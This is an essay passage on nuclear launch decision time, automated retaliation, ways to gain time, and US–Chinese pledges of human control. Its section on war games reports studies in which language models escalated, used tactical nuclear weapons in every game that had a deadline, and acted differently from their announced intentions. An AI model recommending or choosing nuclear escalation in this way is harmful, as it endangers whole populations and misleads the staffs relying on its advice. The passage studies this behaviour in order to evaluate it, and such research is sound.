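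Supporters of faster forces answer that one side's restraint does not keep the other side slow. The navy in the example would lose its launchers if it kept its ten-minute procedure, and its weakness might invite the attack. That is a strong argument for automating defences such as Phalanx, which can stop an incoming missile without threatening the other side's territory. It is a much weaker argument for automating retaliation by submarines, which will still be there an hour later. The case for speed depends on whether a force has to fire first to survive, and governments can change that by building different forces.

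### Language models in war games

Governments are unlikely to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, but staffs may ask one for advice during a crisis, so researchers have tested models in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

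Time pressure had a large effect in a later experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

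The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details. Still, the result weakens the hope that a machine would stay calm when people could not. None of the models ever chose any of the eight concession options.

The games also included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed it there from a lower level of escalation. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. The opponent had to guess, as a real government might have to guess whether the other side meant to fire.

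Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models make a single decision in a board game about whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent without nuclear weapons. When the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five models launched in most runs in every language. Launching always won the game and carried no risk of retaliation, so these rates do not predict what the models would advise in a real crisis. The effect of language is more informative because the strategic situation did not change with it.

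The largest and newest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight models answered each version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

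The answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and in 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff that asks once has a 20 percent chance of receiving that advice, and either way it will not see that the answers vary.

The tests differ too much to yield one rate of escalation. Payne's players were trying to win a long contest, while Jensen and colleagues offered a single choice that always included an option not to escalate. They also had no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gave six models and a group of business students the same crisis exercises, notes that systematic comparisons with people are still scarce. Newer models may behave differently, but a headquarters would have to test the model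 it uses, with its own instructions and documents, and ask each question several times.

### Ways to gain time

Warning satellites already detect a launch within about a minute, so better sensors can add little time. Shortening the five minutes that Blair allows for getting the president and advisers on the line could save more. The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* describes work on sharing satellite data with several command sites at once. If faster communication cut those five minutes to two, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Automating the first two stages would then leave a person more time for the third.

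Forces that can survive a first strike can give a president hours more to decide. A president who relies on submarines can wait until warheads have exploded, or failed to, and so learn whether the warning was real. The Japan Times (2017) reported that some strategists would go further and scrap the land-based missiles. Lowther and McGiffin warn that during the wait, the attack might kill the leadership, cut communications and destroy part of the arsenal. The first two risks are serious because a submarine that never receives an order cannot retaliate. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government is gone.

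Direct communication can help explain a false alarm. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1988 to announce long-range missile launches in advance. A notice works only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, although Norway had announced the launch, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. A hotline is also limited because a government that really had attacked might call to deny it.

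Arms control treaties can remove the fastest weapons. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, including American ones in West Germany, some of which could have hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes. The treaty gave both sides more time to assess a warning of attack, without requiring either to trust the other's software. It ended in 2019, and a replacement would now probably have to include China.

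### American and Chinese statements on human control

Governments have also promised to keep people in charge. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to written accounts of their meeting. The United States had made a more detailed promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made some such commitment.

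The newest understanding is broader but rests mostly on an official's account. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the understanding as covering "major" military actions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

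A rule requiring humans to be involved in every military decision that uses AI might prohibit a ship's gun in automatic mode. A rule covering only major actions would have to specify whether a thousand small strikes in a day count as a major action. "Involved" could also describe a person who approves each attack, one who can only veto it, or one who switched the system on that morning. The 2024 statement covers far less, but its meaning is clearer.

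None of these statements sets a minimum time for the decision. The Pentagon has reported that China is building the satellites and radars for an "early warning counterstrike", a launch before enemy warheads arrive. China could adopt this policy and still keep its promise the way the United States does, by giving a leader a few minutes to decide. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, because a launch system that needs human approval may look the same from outside as one that does not. Hayes proposes that nuclear states share their warning procedures as a first step. Each could then at least see how many people and independent sensors the other consults before it treats an alarm as real.
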